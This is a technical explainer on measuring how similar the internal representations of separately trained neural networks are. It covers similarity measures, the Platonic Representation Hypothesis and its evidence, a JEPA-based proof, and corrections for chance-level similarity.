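# Cross-model agreement in learned representations: how many models, pairs and contrasts a convergence claim needs

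## What it means for two models to share internal structure

Cross-model agreement in learned representations is the degree to which separately trained neural networks arrange the same inputs in the same way internally. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, through a series of steps, each of which produces a list of numbers. Researchers compare these lists across networks, and many report substantial similarity. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that networks are growing more alike as they improve, and are heading towards a common model of reality.

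Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that two models can give the same answers while working from dissimilar internal states, and that a high internal similarity score does not guarantee that two models will behave alike on new inputs.

### From a sentence to a vector

Most current language models are transformers. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) describes this design step by step. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table assigns each token a vector, which is a list of D numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block mixes in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block processes each token separately. Each block adds its result to the vector that came in, and a normalisation step rescales the sum. After the last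 layer, a final matrix converts the vector into scores for the possible next tokens.

A representation is the vector at one chosen layer for one input. A sentence has many tokens, each with its own vector, so getting one vector per sentence requires averaging them or picking one, often the last. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 language models, averaging over the tokens at the second-to-last layer. Each input in such a comparison is called a context. With N contexts, one model yields a table X with N rows and D columns, and a second model yields a table Y.

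The rows of X and Y match, because row 7, for example, comes from the same sentence in both. The columns don't match, so the 17th number in one model has no particular relation to the 17th number in another. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) states that there is "no direct correspondence between the neurons".

For transformers, rotations are a problem as well as the order of the columns. An orthogonal matrix Q rotates or reflects vectors and leaves their lengths and the angles between them unchanged. If we multiply a model's lookup table by Q, every vector enters the stack rotated. Multiplying the input weights of every block by the inverse of Q cancels the rotation before the block does its nonlinear work, and multiplying the block's output weights by Q restores it. We then cancel the rotation one last time in the final matrix.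 The normalisation step does not interfere, because in its simplest form (RMSNorm) it only divides a vector by its length, which Q does not change. Ashkboos and colleagues prove that the new model gives exactly the same output as the old one for every input, although its internal coordinates may all have changed. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that LayerNorm, an older normalisation step, breaks the symmetry because it subtracts the average of the coordinates and so singles out one direction. But Ashkboos and colleagues show how to move that subtraction into the neighbouring weights, after which the theorem applies again.

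Under the theorem, coordinates could be arbitrary, but whether training leaves separate models in different frames is an empirical question. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model. The copies have the same design but different random starting points. McCann fitted a sparse autoencoder to one copy. This is a dictionary of "features" from which the model's vectors can be rebuilt, and interpretability researchers use such dictionaries to work out what a model represents. When the dictionary was applied to the other copies, its reconstructions from the third of the six layers onward were on average worse than guessing the mean vector. After McCann fitted a single rotation per pair of models, the same dictionary recovered 85 to 99 per cent of the variance.

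Interpretability researchers care about shared structure because they usually make a finding in one model, such as a feature that fires on a certain topic or a direction that changes the model's tone when added to its activations. If models share structure, the finding may carry over to others once someone has worked out the change of coordinates; otherwise, each model needs its own investigation. McCann's results give some support to both expectations. Three such steering directions, transferred without rotation, disturbed the other copies' outputs between 1.8 and 10 times as strongly as the original's. Even after rotation, the activations of individual features were only partly correlated across copies, with average correlations between 0.25 and 0.44. Results from nine copies of one small design also provide little evidence about models from different developers.

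### Four measures and what they ignore

A useful measure has to ignore differences that are arbitrary and register the rest. Four measures recur in this literature.

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** came from neuroscience, where *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed it for comparing brain recordings with computational models, a setting with the same problem of unmatched units. For each model one computes the distance between every two contexts, giving a table of distances. The score is the correlation between the two tables:

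$$\mathrm{RSA} = \mathrm{corr}\big(D^{X}_{ij},\, D^{Y}_{ij}\big) \quad \text{over all context pairs } i<j$$

The correlation is usually Spearman's, which uses only the rank order of the distances. It doesn't compare columns of X directly with columns of Y, so the columns don't need to be matched.

**Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA)**, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for neural networks, compares tables of dot products instead of distances. After subtracting each column's mean from X and Y,

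$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where the F-norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Because it works with dot products and not ranks, contexts far from the average weigh heavily in it.

**Mutual kNN** looks only at neighbourhoods. For each context i, one finds its k nearest neighbours in each model, $S_X(i)$ and $S_Y(i)$, and counts the overlap:

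$$\text{mutual kNN} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|S_X(i)\cap S_Y(i)|}{k}$$

How far apart the distant contexts lie makes no difference to it.

**Procrustes alignment** takes the direct route. It searches for the rotation or reflection Q that brings one model's vectors as close as possible to the other's, and reports the gap that remains:

$$d = \min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F$$

A Procrustes distance of zero means a perfect fit. The two models' vectors must have the same number of dimensions, or be preprocessed so that they do. Unlike the other three measures, Procrustes also yields a usable map from one model to the other, which McCann needed.

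| Measure | Ignores rotation? | Ignores uniform scaling? | Ignores any invertible linear map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, ordinary (Euclidean) distance | yes | yes | no |
| RSA, correlation distance | not fully | yes | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no |
| Mutual kNN | yes | yes | no |
| Procrustes | yes | only if both tables are first set to the same size | no |

RSA with correlation distance is a common choice, and Wu and Khosla used it. Klabunde and colleagues list it as not invariant to rotation, because correlating two vectors means first subtracting each vector's average across its coordinates, and that average changes when the axes are rotated. The effect is probably small in vectors with hundreds or thousands of coordinates, since it involves only one direction. For Procrustes, *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) normalises the representations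 before the fit to deal with scale.

The last column of the table reflects a dispute over whether a measure should ignore all invertible linear maps. Some researchers argue that it should, because although such a map can stretch some directions and shrink others, the next layer's weights could undo it just as they could undo a rotation. Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons against this. The first is a theorem that such a measure returns the same score whatever the vectors are, once a representation has at least as many coordinates as there are contexts and the contexts' vectors are linearly independent. The measure would therefore be useless for comparing representations of 500 sentences in Pythia-70m, which has 512 coordinates. The second is that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, is sensitive to the scale of different directions, and networks trained from different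 starting points develop similar directions of large variation. A measure that ignores scale cannot distinguish two networks that match in these main directions from two that match only in minor ones. These reasons seem persuasive for measuring similarity, but less so for predicting one model's states from another's, where researchers do fit unrestricted linear maps.

### A worked example

Suppose two toy models represent each sentence with two numbers. The values here are invented.

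| Context | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: "The river rose." | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B: "The bank flooded." | (1, 0) | (0, 4) |
| C: "The bank failed." | (5, 0) | (0, 5) |
| D: "The lender failed." | (5, 2) | (−2, 5) |

A quarter turn carries A, C and D from their places in Model 1 exactly onto their places in Model 2, although the models look unrelated when compared one coordinate at a time. Sentence C, for example, has all its weight on the first number in Model 1 and on the second in Model 2. The real difference is where the models place B, the sentence with the ambiguous word: Model 1 puts it beside the other sentence about water, and Model 2 puts it beside the other sentence containing "bank".

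For RSA, list the six distances in each model and rank them. Squared distances give the same ranks and are easier to work out.

| Context pair | Squared distance, Model 1 (rank) | Squared distance, Model 2 (rank) | Rank difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 (1) | 16 (4) | 9 |
| A–C | 25 (5) | 25 (5) | 0 |
| A–D | 29 (6) | 29 (6) | 0 |
| B–C | 16 (3) | 1 (1) | 4 |
| B–D | 20 (4) | 5 (3) | 1 |
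| C–D | 4 (2) | 4 (2) | 0 |

The last column sums to 14. Spearman's formula for six items then gives 1 − (6 × 14)/(6 × 35) = 0.60.

Mutual kNN with k = 1 compares each sentence's single nearest neighbour in the two models. In Model 1, A and B are each other's nearest neighbour, and so are C and D. In Model 2, A's nearest neighbour is B, B's is C, C's is B and D's is C. The models agree only on A and D, so the score is 2/4 = 0.50. Two models with nothing in common would average 1/3, because each sentence has only three possible neighbours. This chance level is the null baseline. With k = 2, the score rises to 0.875 and the baseline to 2/3. With k = 3, the score is 1 for any two models.

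With the column means removed, the numerator of CKA is 278.5 and the two norms in the denominator are 21.91 and 17.78, which gives a CKA of 0.72. The Procrustes distance between the centred tables is 6.84 before any rotation and 2.57 after the best rotation.

So the same two models score 0.50, 0.60, 0.72 or 0.875, depending on the measure and its settings. All four numbers are correct, but comparing a CKA value from one study with an RSA value from another makes little sense. The choice of sentences matters at least as much, since the two models agree perfectly on all four measures if B is removed.

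### Agreement, generality and convergence

Reports of shared structure can make three quite different claims, and the evidence needed differs for each.

The most modest claim is that the models examined agree on the contexts examined. This is agreement in the narrow sense, a level of similarity at a single point in time. Two models and a score clearly above the null baseline are enough to support it.

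A researcher may claim that models of a certain kind agree, such as open language models or transformers trained on web text. The models in the study are then a sample from a larger population, and how far the claim generalizes depends on the size of the sample and how the researcher chose it. Ten models from one developer may be very consistent with each other and still provide little evidence about an eleventh from another developer.

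Convergence is the claim that similarity rises as models become larger or more capable. If small models score 0.6 with each other and large ones do too, the models agree but show no convergence, whereas a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is convergence even though agreement remains low. Wu and Khosla find that their models agree better on the broad layout of sentences than on close neighbourhoods, but add that this does not imply that broad agreement grows faster with capability. Testing for convergence requires models at several levels of ability that are otherwise comparable, which is hard to arrange. If the largest models in a study come from fewer developers than the small ones, their higher scores may reflect similarities between models from the same developer.

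### The samples behind a score

A published figure such as "average similarity 0.5" depends on several choices. The most visible is the roster of models included. According to Klabunde and colleagues, the usual way to score a roster is to compute the similarity measure for every pair of models and average the results. M models give M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so the 16 models in Wu and Khosla's study give 120.

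The 120 pairs come from only 16 models, so their scores are not 120 independent observations. Each model appears in 15 pairs, so replacing a single unusual model changes an eighth of the scores. The mix of models also matters. A model family is a developer's line of models that share much of their design, data or tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). If the 16 models came from four families of four, 24 of the 120 pairs would be within a family and 96 would be across families, and the average would combine both kinds.

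The contexts are also a sample. Using the same measure, Wu and Khosla found an average RSA of 0.48 across a varied set of sentences but 0.33 among sentences that shared one grammatical form. The number of contexts matters too. When Williams and colleagues computed a rotation-invariant distance between image networks on increasing numbers of images, the value was still rising at 10,000. As with models, the number of pairs grows faster than the number of contexts. A set of 1,000 sentences gives 499,500 distances, but distances that involve the same sentence are not independent.

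Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, with people in place of models. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that an error estimate based only on variation between subjects does not justify conclusions about new stimuli. A researcher who wants to generalise to new subjects and new stimuli has to account for chance in the selection of both. The same reasoning applies to models and sentences, although the comparison is imperfect because nobody draws language models at random from a population.

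Some studies compare concepts instead of single sentences, and their contrasts are a further sample. A contrast is a matched pair of inputs that differ in one chosen property, such as a sentence and its negation. Subtracting one input's vector from the other's, and averaging the differences over many contrasts, gives a direction that represents the concept in that model. McCann built the Pythia steering directions for three concepts with a looser version of this method, taking the difference between the averages of two opposed groups of 20 sentences. A conclusion about concepts in general would rest on a sample of three, no matter how many sentences were used for each.

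Finally, the score depends on the choice of layers. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 possible layer pairs. Wu and Khosla fixed the layer in advance for their main analyses, which gives one score per pair of models. The best score from all 1,024 layer pairs would be higher, but part of the increase would appear even if the models had nothing in common.

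## The 2024 Platonic Representation study and its sample

The current debate over convergence began with a position paper that Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented at a machine learning conference in 2024. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) traces the paper to early 2023, when the group began to discuss what happens inside networks as they grow. Earlier studies had found similar representations in separately trained vision models, but two models trained on the same images may resemble each other only because both learned the quirks of those images. Agreement between a model trained only on images and one trained only on text is harder to explain that way.

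### The hypothesis and the case for it

Huh and colleagues treat images and sentences as projections of one underlying reality, like the shadows on the wall in Plato's allegory of the cave. They claim that strong models come to represent the world in similar ways, and that they converge on a statistical model of the events behind the data. Similarity scores are mainly evidence about the first claim, since two models could also agree because photographers and caption writers have the same habits.

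"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. Each task a model must solve rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model trained on many tasks. Larger models can express more functions, so they are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one, while small models settle on different approximations. Deep networks also favour simple solutions, and the paper argues that this bias grows with size and keeps large models from using their capacity to fit the same data in different ways. These arguments predict the direction of change but not how similar two models of a given size should be.

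Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which convergence has to happen. Every event in this world produces exactly one image and one caption, and either is enough to identify the event. A model sees pairs of observations and learns to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random, scoring each pair by the dot product of its two vectors. The best possible score is, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two observations occur together than they would by chance:

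$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

Images and captions both correspond one to one with events, so the probabilities on the right are the same for both. A vision model and a language model of this type would therefore have the same table of dot products, apart from the constant, and their CKA would be 1.

### Seventy-eight vision models

The first experiment compared 78 vision models with each other. Of these, 17 were vision transformers of various sizes. Some were trained to classify images or fill in masked parts of them, some were DINO models, which learn from images without labels, and some were CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. The other 61 were ResNets, an older design: one untrained ResNet-50, 11 trained ResNet-50s and 49 trained ResNet-18s, which are smaller. All 60 trained ResNets used a contrastive objective, which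 pulls together the vectors of related images and pushes the rest apart. They differed mainly in their training images, many of which were synthetic.

To measure ability, the researchers used the 19 classification tasks of the VTAB benchmark. They counted a task as solved if a model reached at least 80 per cent of the best result among the 78 models. They then grouped the models by performance and averaged the mutual kNN scores within each group, with k = 10 and 1,000 photographs of places. Agreement was higher within groups whose models solved more tasks.

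The caption describes the figure's error bars as standard errors but doesn't name the unit they were computed over. If the unit is the pair, the bars are too short, because many pairs share a model. The strongest group also probably consists largely of transformers, and some of these are closely related, since the roster includes both CLIP models and versions of CLIP fine-tuned on another dataset. Some of the rise may therefore come from similarity between related models.

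### Vision models against language models

In the second and better-known experiment, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and computed mutual kNN with k = 10. This score compares an image's neighbours among the images with its caption's neighbours among the captions, so the two models can take different kinds of input.

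The language models came from three families: BLOOM, LLaMA and OpenLLaMA, an open re-creation of LLaMA. The vision models were transformers from the first experiment. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), a later study on the same benchmark, lists 12 language models from these families and 17 vision transformers, for a total of 204 pairs. Quanta Magazine gives 11 language models and five vision models. Those five may be types of vision model, since the paper names five types: image classifiers, masked autoencoders, DINOv2, CLIP and fine-tuned CLIP.

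The researchers gave each pair of models the highest score across all pairs of their layers, of which there can be several hundred. For each layer, they averaged the language model's vectors over all tokens, took the vision model's summary token, cut off extreme values and scaled every vector to length one. They had also tried the language model's last token, which gave no strong signal of alignment. Trying both was reasonable, but it means the results influenced the choice of method to some extent.

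"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measured language ability as 1 minus bits-per-byte on 4 million tokens of web text. Bits-per-byte is the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a text, so a model that predicts the text better needs fewer bits. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes models with different tokenizers comparable.

The scores rose roughly linearly with language ability, and stronger vision models also agreed better with language models. CLIP models, whose training included captions, scored higher than the others, and fine-tuning them on image classification lowered their scores. The highest score was about 0.16, so a caption and its image shared 1.6 of their ten neighbours on average. Two unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours out of ten at any fixed pair of layers, and somewhat more at the best pair. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in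 *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, find that correcting for chance removes the trend in global similarity but not the trend in local neighbourhoods.

The idealised argument predicts that whole tables of similarities become equal, which is what CKA tests. But Huh and colleagues report that their first attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same type. They chose to compare neighbourhoods instead, reasoning that it may not matter exactly how dissimilar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. The trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours in a hybrid of the two measures. They also report that CLIP models aligned with language models both globally and locally, whereas image classifiers did so only locally. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the idealised argument, that better models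 agree more about which things are close to each other.

### What was averaged, and what the authors concede

Each score in the main figure is an average over 1,024 captions for one pair of models. The figure has no error bars, and the paper reports no estimate of how the trend would change with a different set of language models. This estimate matters because the sample has only a dozen models from three families, two of which are closely related. If the weaker models come mostly from one family and the stronger ones from another, a difference between families will look like an effect of ability.

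The researchers do report variation between language models in a smaller experiment on captions. They had a language model shorten detailed image descriptions to various lengths, and found that longer descriptions gave higher agreement, averaged over all the vision and language models. The error bars are standard deviations across language models, so they show how much the models in the study differ, not the uncertainty about models outside it.

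In another comparison, "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" added newer families, including Llama 3, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo, and plotted each language model's alignment with DINOv2 against its scores on tests of common-sense reasoning and school mathematics. Alignment rose steadily with common-sense scores, while the relation with mathematics scores looked more like a sudden rise. Since larger models do better at nearly everything, these correlations can't establish that shared structure causes the better results.

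Huh and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Images and sentences carry different information, since a caption can't convey all of a solar eclipse and a picture can't express "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their idealised argument holds strictly only when no information is lost in this way; otherwise, they expect the shared information to cap the agreement. They see less convergence in robotics, and think systems built for one narrow purpose may never converge. Researchers' shared tastes and hardware may also push models towards the same designs. They leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with large differences still to explain.

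Others have questioned the choice of inputs. Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley who advised three of the four authors, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia images and captions contain very similar information by design, while much of what we encounter in the world is hard to translate between images and words. Christopher Wolfram of the University of Chicago pointed out in the same article that testing on one dataset does not show how far the result generalises.

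### A proof for another kind of training

Balestriero and LeCun (October 2026) proved a version of the hypothesis for a different family of models in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to give similar vectors to the two inputs in a positive pair, which its designer has declared to be views of the same thing, instead of predicting words or pixels. A second term in the training objective prevents the trivial solution in which every input gets the same vector.

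The proof assumes a world with a finite number of states. Each type of data, or modality, renders every state as an observation, such as a photograph or a caption, and different states never produce the same observation. Suppose the positive pairs link the same states equally often in every modality, and that training reaches the true optimum, which is unique except for rotation. Then the optimal encoder f for modality m satisfies

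$$f_m(g_m(z)) = Q_m\,h(z)$$

where z is the state, g renders it, Q is a rotation or reflection, and h is one embedding of the world common to all modalities. The proof is short. Replace every photograph and every caption with the name of the state it shows, and the two training problems become the same problem, with the same solutions.

Uniqueness is the hardest condition to meet. Balestriero and LeCun prove it for models that minimise the squared distance between the vectors of a positive pair while keeping the coordinates uncorrelated and of equal variance. Such a model with k coordinates finds the k leading patterns (eigenvectors) in the network of links that positive pairs form between states. If patterns k and k + 1 are equally strong, training could settle on either, so the proof requires a gap in strength between them. It also requires the model to compare the two vectors directly,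 because if the model instead learns to predict one from the other, any invertible linear map of a perfect solution is equally good (*Social-JEPA*, 2026).

When the positive pairs differ between modalities, a second theorem limits the damage:

$$\text{misalignment} \le \frac{2\sqrt{2}}{\delta}\,\lVert K_1-K_2\rVert_F$$

Misalignment is the root-mean-square distance left after the best rotation, each K is the normalised table of links for one modality, and δ is the gap. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the actual error never exceeded 18 per cent of the theorem's bound, so the bound is loose in practice.

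The most important choice is therefore which inputs count as a pair. Balestriero and LeCun call two inputs good views when they are separate observations of one scene, such as two people's captions of a photograph. Those captions share little besides the scene, whereas two fragments of a single caption also share its author's choice of words. A model trained on such bad views uses some of its coordinates to encode wording, which no rotation can match to anything in an image.

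Next-token prediction, the usual way to train language models, resembles the bad case. Balestriero and LeCun show that its objective has the form of a JEPA whose positive pair is a passage and the token that follows it, both from the same document. They expect such a model to encode style and wording along with content, but they present this as a prediction to test because their result on bad views does not strictly cover it. They also show that perfect next-token prediction determines the internal vectors at best up to an invertible linear map. Two language models could therefore predict identical probabilities and still score as different on RSA, CKA, mutual kNN and Procrustes, none of which is invariant to such a map.

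### Good views in practice

Balestriero and LeCun isolated the effect of the views in a small experiment. They trained the same text network from scratch on captions of 29,000 photographs, five per photograph, and compared it with a separately trained image model on 1,000 test pairs. Mutual kNN (k = 10) was 0.062 when the views were different captions of one photograph, 0.047 when they were fragments of one caption, and 0.042 with next-token prediction, against a chance level of 0.010. The order was the same in all three training runs.

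They then moved to the texts of up to 940 million web images and to the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs of the 2024 study, with DINOv2 as the vision model. A text model with 109 million parameters reached 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples. The same network trained on next-token prediction reached 0.111 after 900 million samples, 42 times as many. This ratio may be too high, because the next-token model could have reached that level sooner and they scored no earlier checkpoint of it. The number of text tokens differs by a factor of only 14, because each good-view sample contains three texts.

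With 900 million samples of its own, the good-view model scored 0.184, above all ten language models in the comparison.

| Text model | 1,024 Wikipedia pairs | 5,000 COCO pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.102 | 0.100 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.108 | 0.089 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.118 | 0.101 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.130 | 0.106 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.128 | 0.104 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.154 | 0.108 |
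| Mistral-7B | 0.140 | 0.112 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.145 | 0.109 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.151 | 0.113 |
| Good-view model, 109M | 0.184 | 0.161 |
| Chance | 0.010 | 0.002 |

The 0.184 is the mean of three training runs. A fourth run, with a different weight on one term of the objective, scored 0.121, and the researchers chose the weight for the later runs after seeing that result. The mean of all four is 0.168, still higher than every language model's score. A more serious qualification is that an image captioner wrote two of the three texts for each image, so the text model received visual information indirectly. In a smaller version of the experiment, replacing the captioner's texts with a paraphrase of the original web text lowered the score from 0.107 to 0.060. The lead over large language models therefore depends on the captioner's texts, unlike the lead over next-token prediction on identical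 texts.

Within the Qwen family, a language model 144 times larger than another scores 0.052 higher on the Wikipedia pairs and 0.008 higher on COCO, a set of everyday photographs with captions. Mistral-7B outscores Qwen2.5-32B on both. Balestriero and LeCun resampled the Wikipedia pairs and found 95 per cent intervals of about ±0.015 for the difference between one of their text models and a language model, so many neighbouring language-model rows are probably indistinguishable. Those intervals reflect only the choice of captions. No interval in the study covers the choice of models, and all ten come from three developers.

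### What the theorem leaves to measurement

Existing language models do not meet the theorem's sufficient condition for agreement. They may still agree closely for other reasons, but only measurement can show how closely. Neither study measured how well language models agree with one another. Two language models could each share 1.5 of ten neighbours with the same vision model and still share many or few with each other.

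Recent findings conflict on what kind of map connects existing models. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, report that no linear map aligns current vision and language representations, and expect this to persist at any scale. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports approximate agreement up to a rotation.

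The theorem also does not predict whether agreement between language models and other models keeps rising with ability. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) finds the 2024 trend much weaker when measured among a million examples, while *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that it continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative.

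## Chance similarity: 204 vision-language pairs retested against shuffled data

Two models with nothing in common can still get a high similarity score. This score depends on the number of coordinates in their vectors, the number of contexts and the number of layers the researcher searches. Larger language models usually have wider vectors and more layers, so raw scores may rise with size even if the models are not becoming more alike. Gröger and colleagues developed a correction for this and applied it to the image-caption comparison in the 2024 study. After the correction, the trend in local neighbourhoods remained but the trend in global similarity largely disappeared, though other researchers now dispute the finding about global similarity.

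### Width and the number of contexts

Suppose every number in the tables X and Y is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, so that no coordinate of X has any true relation to a coordinate of Y. In a sample of n contexts, every pair of coordinates still shows some covariance by chance, and the average square of this covariance is 1/(n − 1). CKA adds up these squares, which can't cancel out because they are never negative. If both models have width d (d coordinates each), the sum over all d² pairs is about d²/n.

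CKA divides this sum by a measure of how strongly the coordinates vary within each model. For noise, that measure is about d + d²/n, where d comes from the variances and d²/n from chance covariances within a model. The score of two unrelated models is therefore about

$$\frac{d^2/n}{d+d^2/n}=\frac{d}{d+n}$$

When n is much larger than d, this is close to d/n, the rate that Gröger and colleagues derive. For models of different widths, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give the formula

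$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+n/d_X)(1+n/d_Y)}}$$

Mutual kNN has a much simpler baseline. If two models are unrelated, each of a context's k neighbours in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being among its k neighbours in the other, so the expected score is k/(n − 1) regardless of the models' widths.

| Width d of both models | Contexts n | d/n | Chance CKA for noise | Chance mutual kNN, k = 10 |
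|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1,024 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.0098 |
| 4,096 | 1,024 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.0098 |
| 768 | 40,960 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.00024 |
| 4,096 | 40,960 | 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.00024 |

With 1,024 contexts, widening both models from 768 to 4,096 coordinates nearly doubles the CKA of pure noise, to 0.80. Using 40 times as many contexts at the larger width lowers it to 0.09. In the 2024 study, the ratio of coordinates to samples (d/n) ranged from 0.19 to 8.

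Width also inflates the score of models that really are related. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for two noisy copies of a shared signal, CKA approaches 1 as the width grows and the number of contexts stays fixed, even if the true value is, say, 0.25.

The vectors of trained models are not pure noise, though, and they usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA over all ways of mismatching the contexts:

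$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1},\qquad \mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here the λ's are the variances along a model's principal directions, and PR, the participation ratio, measures how many directions the model effectively uses. If 50 directions have equal variance and the others have none, PR is 50. Two models with 4,096 coordinates but an effective dimension of 50 would have a chance CKA of 50/1,023, or 0.05, instead of 0.80. Nominal width is therefore a poor guide to a particular model's baseline, though it can be a reasonable one within a family. Gröger and colleagues compared vision transformers of different sizes on the same 1,024 images, and the correction needed for each pair rose with the pair's combined width (correlation 0.88).

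### Correcting CKA with a formula

The inflation comes from the diagonals of the two n × n tables of dot products that CKA compares. Each diagonal entry is a context's dot product with itself, which is large in any model, so the diagonals match even if the rest of the tables do not. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the centring to compensate. Its average over mismatched contexts is exactly zero, and it can take negative values.

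Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, demonstrated the difference on random numbers. They compared a table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with tables that had the same number of rows but between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steeply with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed at zero. By the formula above, ordinary CKA rises from about 0.07 to 0.71, where it levels off because only one of the tables gets wider.

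They found the same problem in brain scans of three people who had looked at 720 images. Ordinary CKA between the scans and the layers of an image classifier was only slightly higher when the scans were in the correct order than when they were shuffled so that they no longer matched the images. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled scans and, in early visual areas, slightly positive for the correctly ordered ones.

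Chun and colleagues object to one conclusion from this work, that debiased CKA no longer depends on the number of recorded neurons. It returns zero for random tables because it corrects for the limited number of images. If the true similarity is above zero and researchers record only some of the neurons, debiased CKA is too low, by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_X-1}{Q_X}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_Y-1}{Q_Y}\right)}}$$

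where Q is the number of recorded neurons and γ the effective dimension of the whole population. With 200 neurons from each of two populations of effective dimension 300, a perfect match would score only 0.40. Chun and colleagues remove this error by also leaving out the terms in which a neuron is paired with itself.

This second correction is important for brain recordings but less so for language models, because a researcher can read out every coordinate of a model's layer. On synthetic data, Gröger and colleagues found that their method, described below, agreed closely with debiased CKA. The estimator from Chun and colleagues stayed near its maximum when there was a shared signal and fluctuated widely around zero when there was none. Debiased CKA describes the coordinates at hand, while Chun and colleagues' estimator describes a larger population from which those coordinates are a sample.

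Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no estimator of CKA or of the squared Procrustes distance is unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated samples. They propose measuring the squared distance between the two centred tables of dot products instead. This distance has an unbiased estimator, but it lacks CKA's fixed scale from 0 to 1.

### Searching for the best layers

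Debiasing deals with a single pair of layers, while the 2024 study reported the best of all pairs. If the models have L_A and L_B layers, there are M = L_A × L_B scores to choose from. Gröger and colleagues show that for unrelated models

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{highest score}] \le \mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where μ is the average chance score, σ describes its spread and C is a constant. The bound holds even if the scores depend on each other.

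Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers between them, and a 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768. If the scores were independent and followed a normal distribution, the highest would lie on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean in the first case and 3.2 in the second. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real increase is smaller.

The search over 768 pairs matters little for mutual kNN. With k = 10 and 1,024 contexts, the standard deviation of the chance score is roughly 0.001 if the overlaps of different contexts are nearly independent. The search would then raise the chance score from 0.010 to about 0.013, while the highest score in the 2024 study was about 0.16.

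CKA is more vulnerable because its baseline differs between layers. Searching for the highest score tends to select layers with a high effective dimension, even if they are no more similar to the other model. A deeper model has more such layers, and if it is also wider, their baselines are likely to be higher. When Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated models with d/n = 8 and between 2 and 128 layers, the highest CKA rose with the number of layers.

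### Shuffling the contexts

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance score directly instead of deriving it for each measure. They match each image with the caption of a randomly chosen image and repeat the whole analysis. The procedure for a maximum over layers is as follows.

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and note the highest, T.
2. Draw a random order of the contexts and apply it to every layer of one of the models.
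3. Recompute the scores for all pairs of layers and note the highest again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times, with a new random order each time. Gröger and colleagues use 200 to 500 repetitions.
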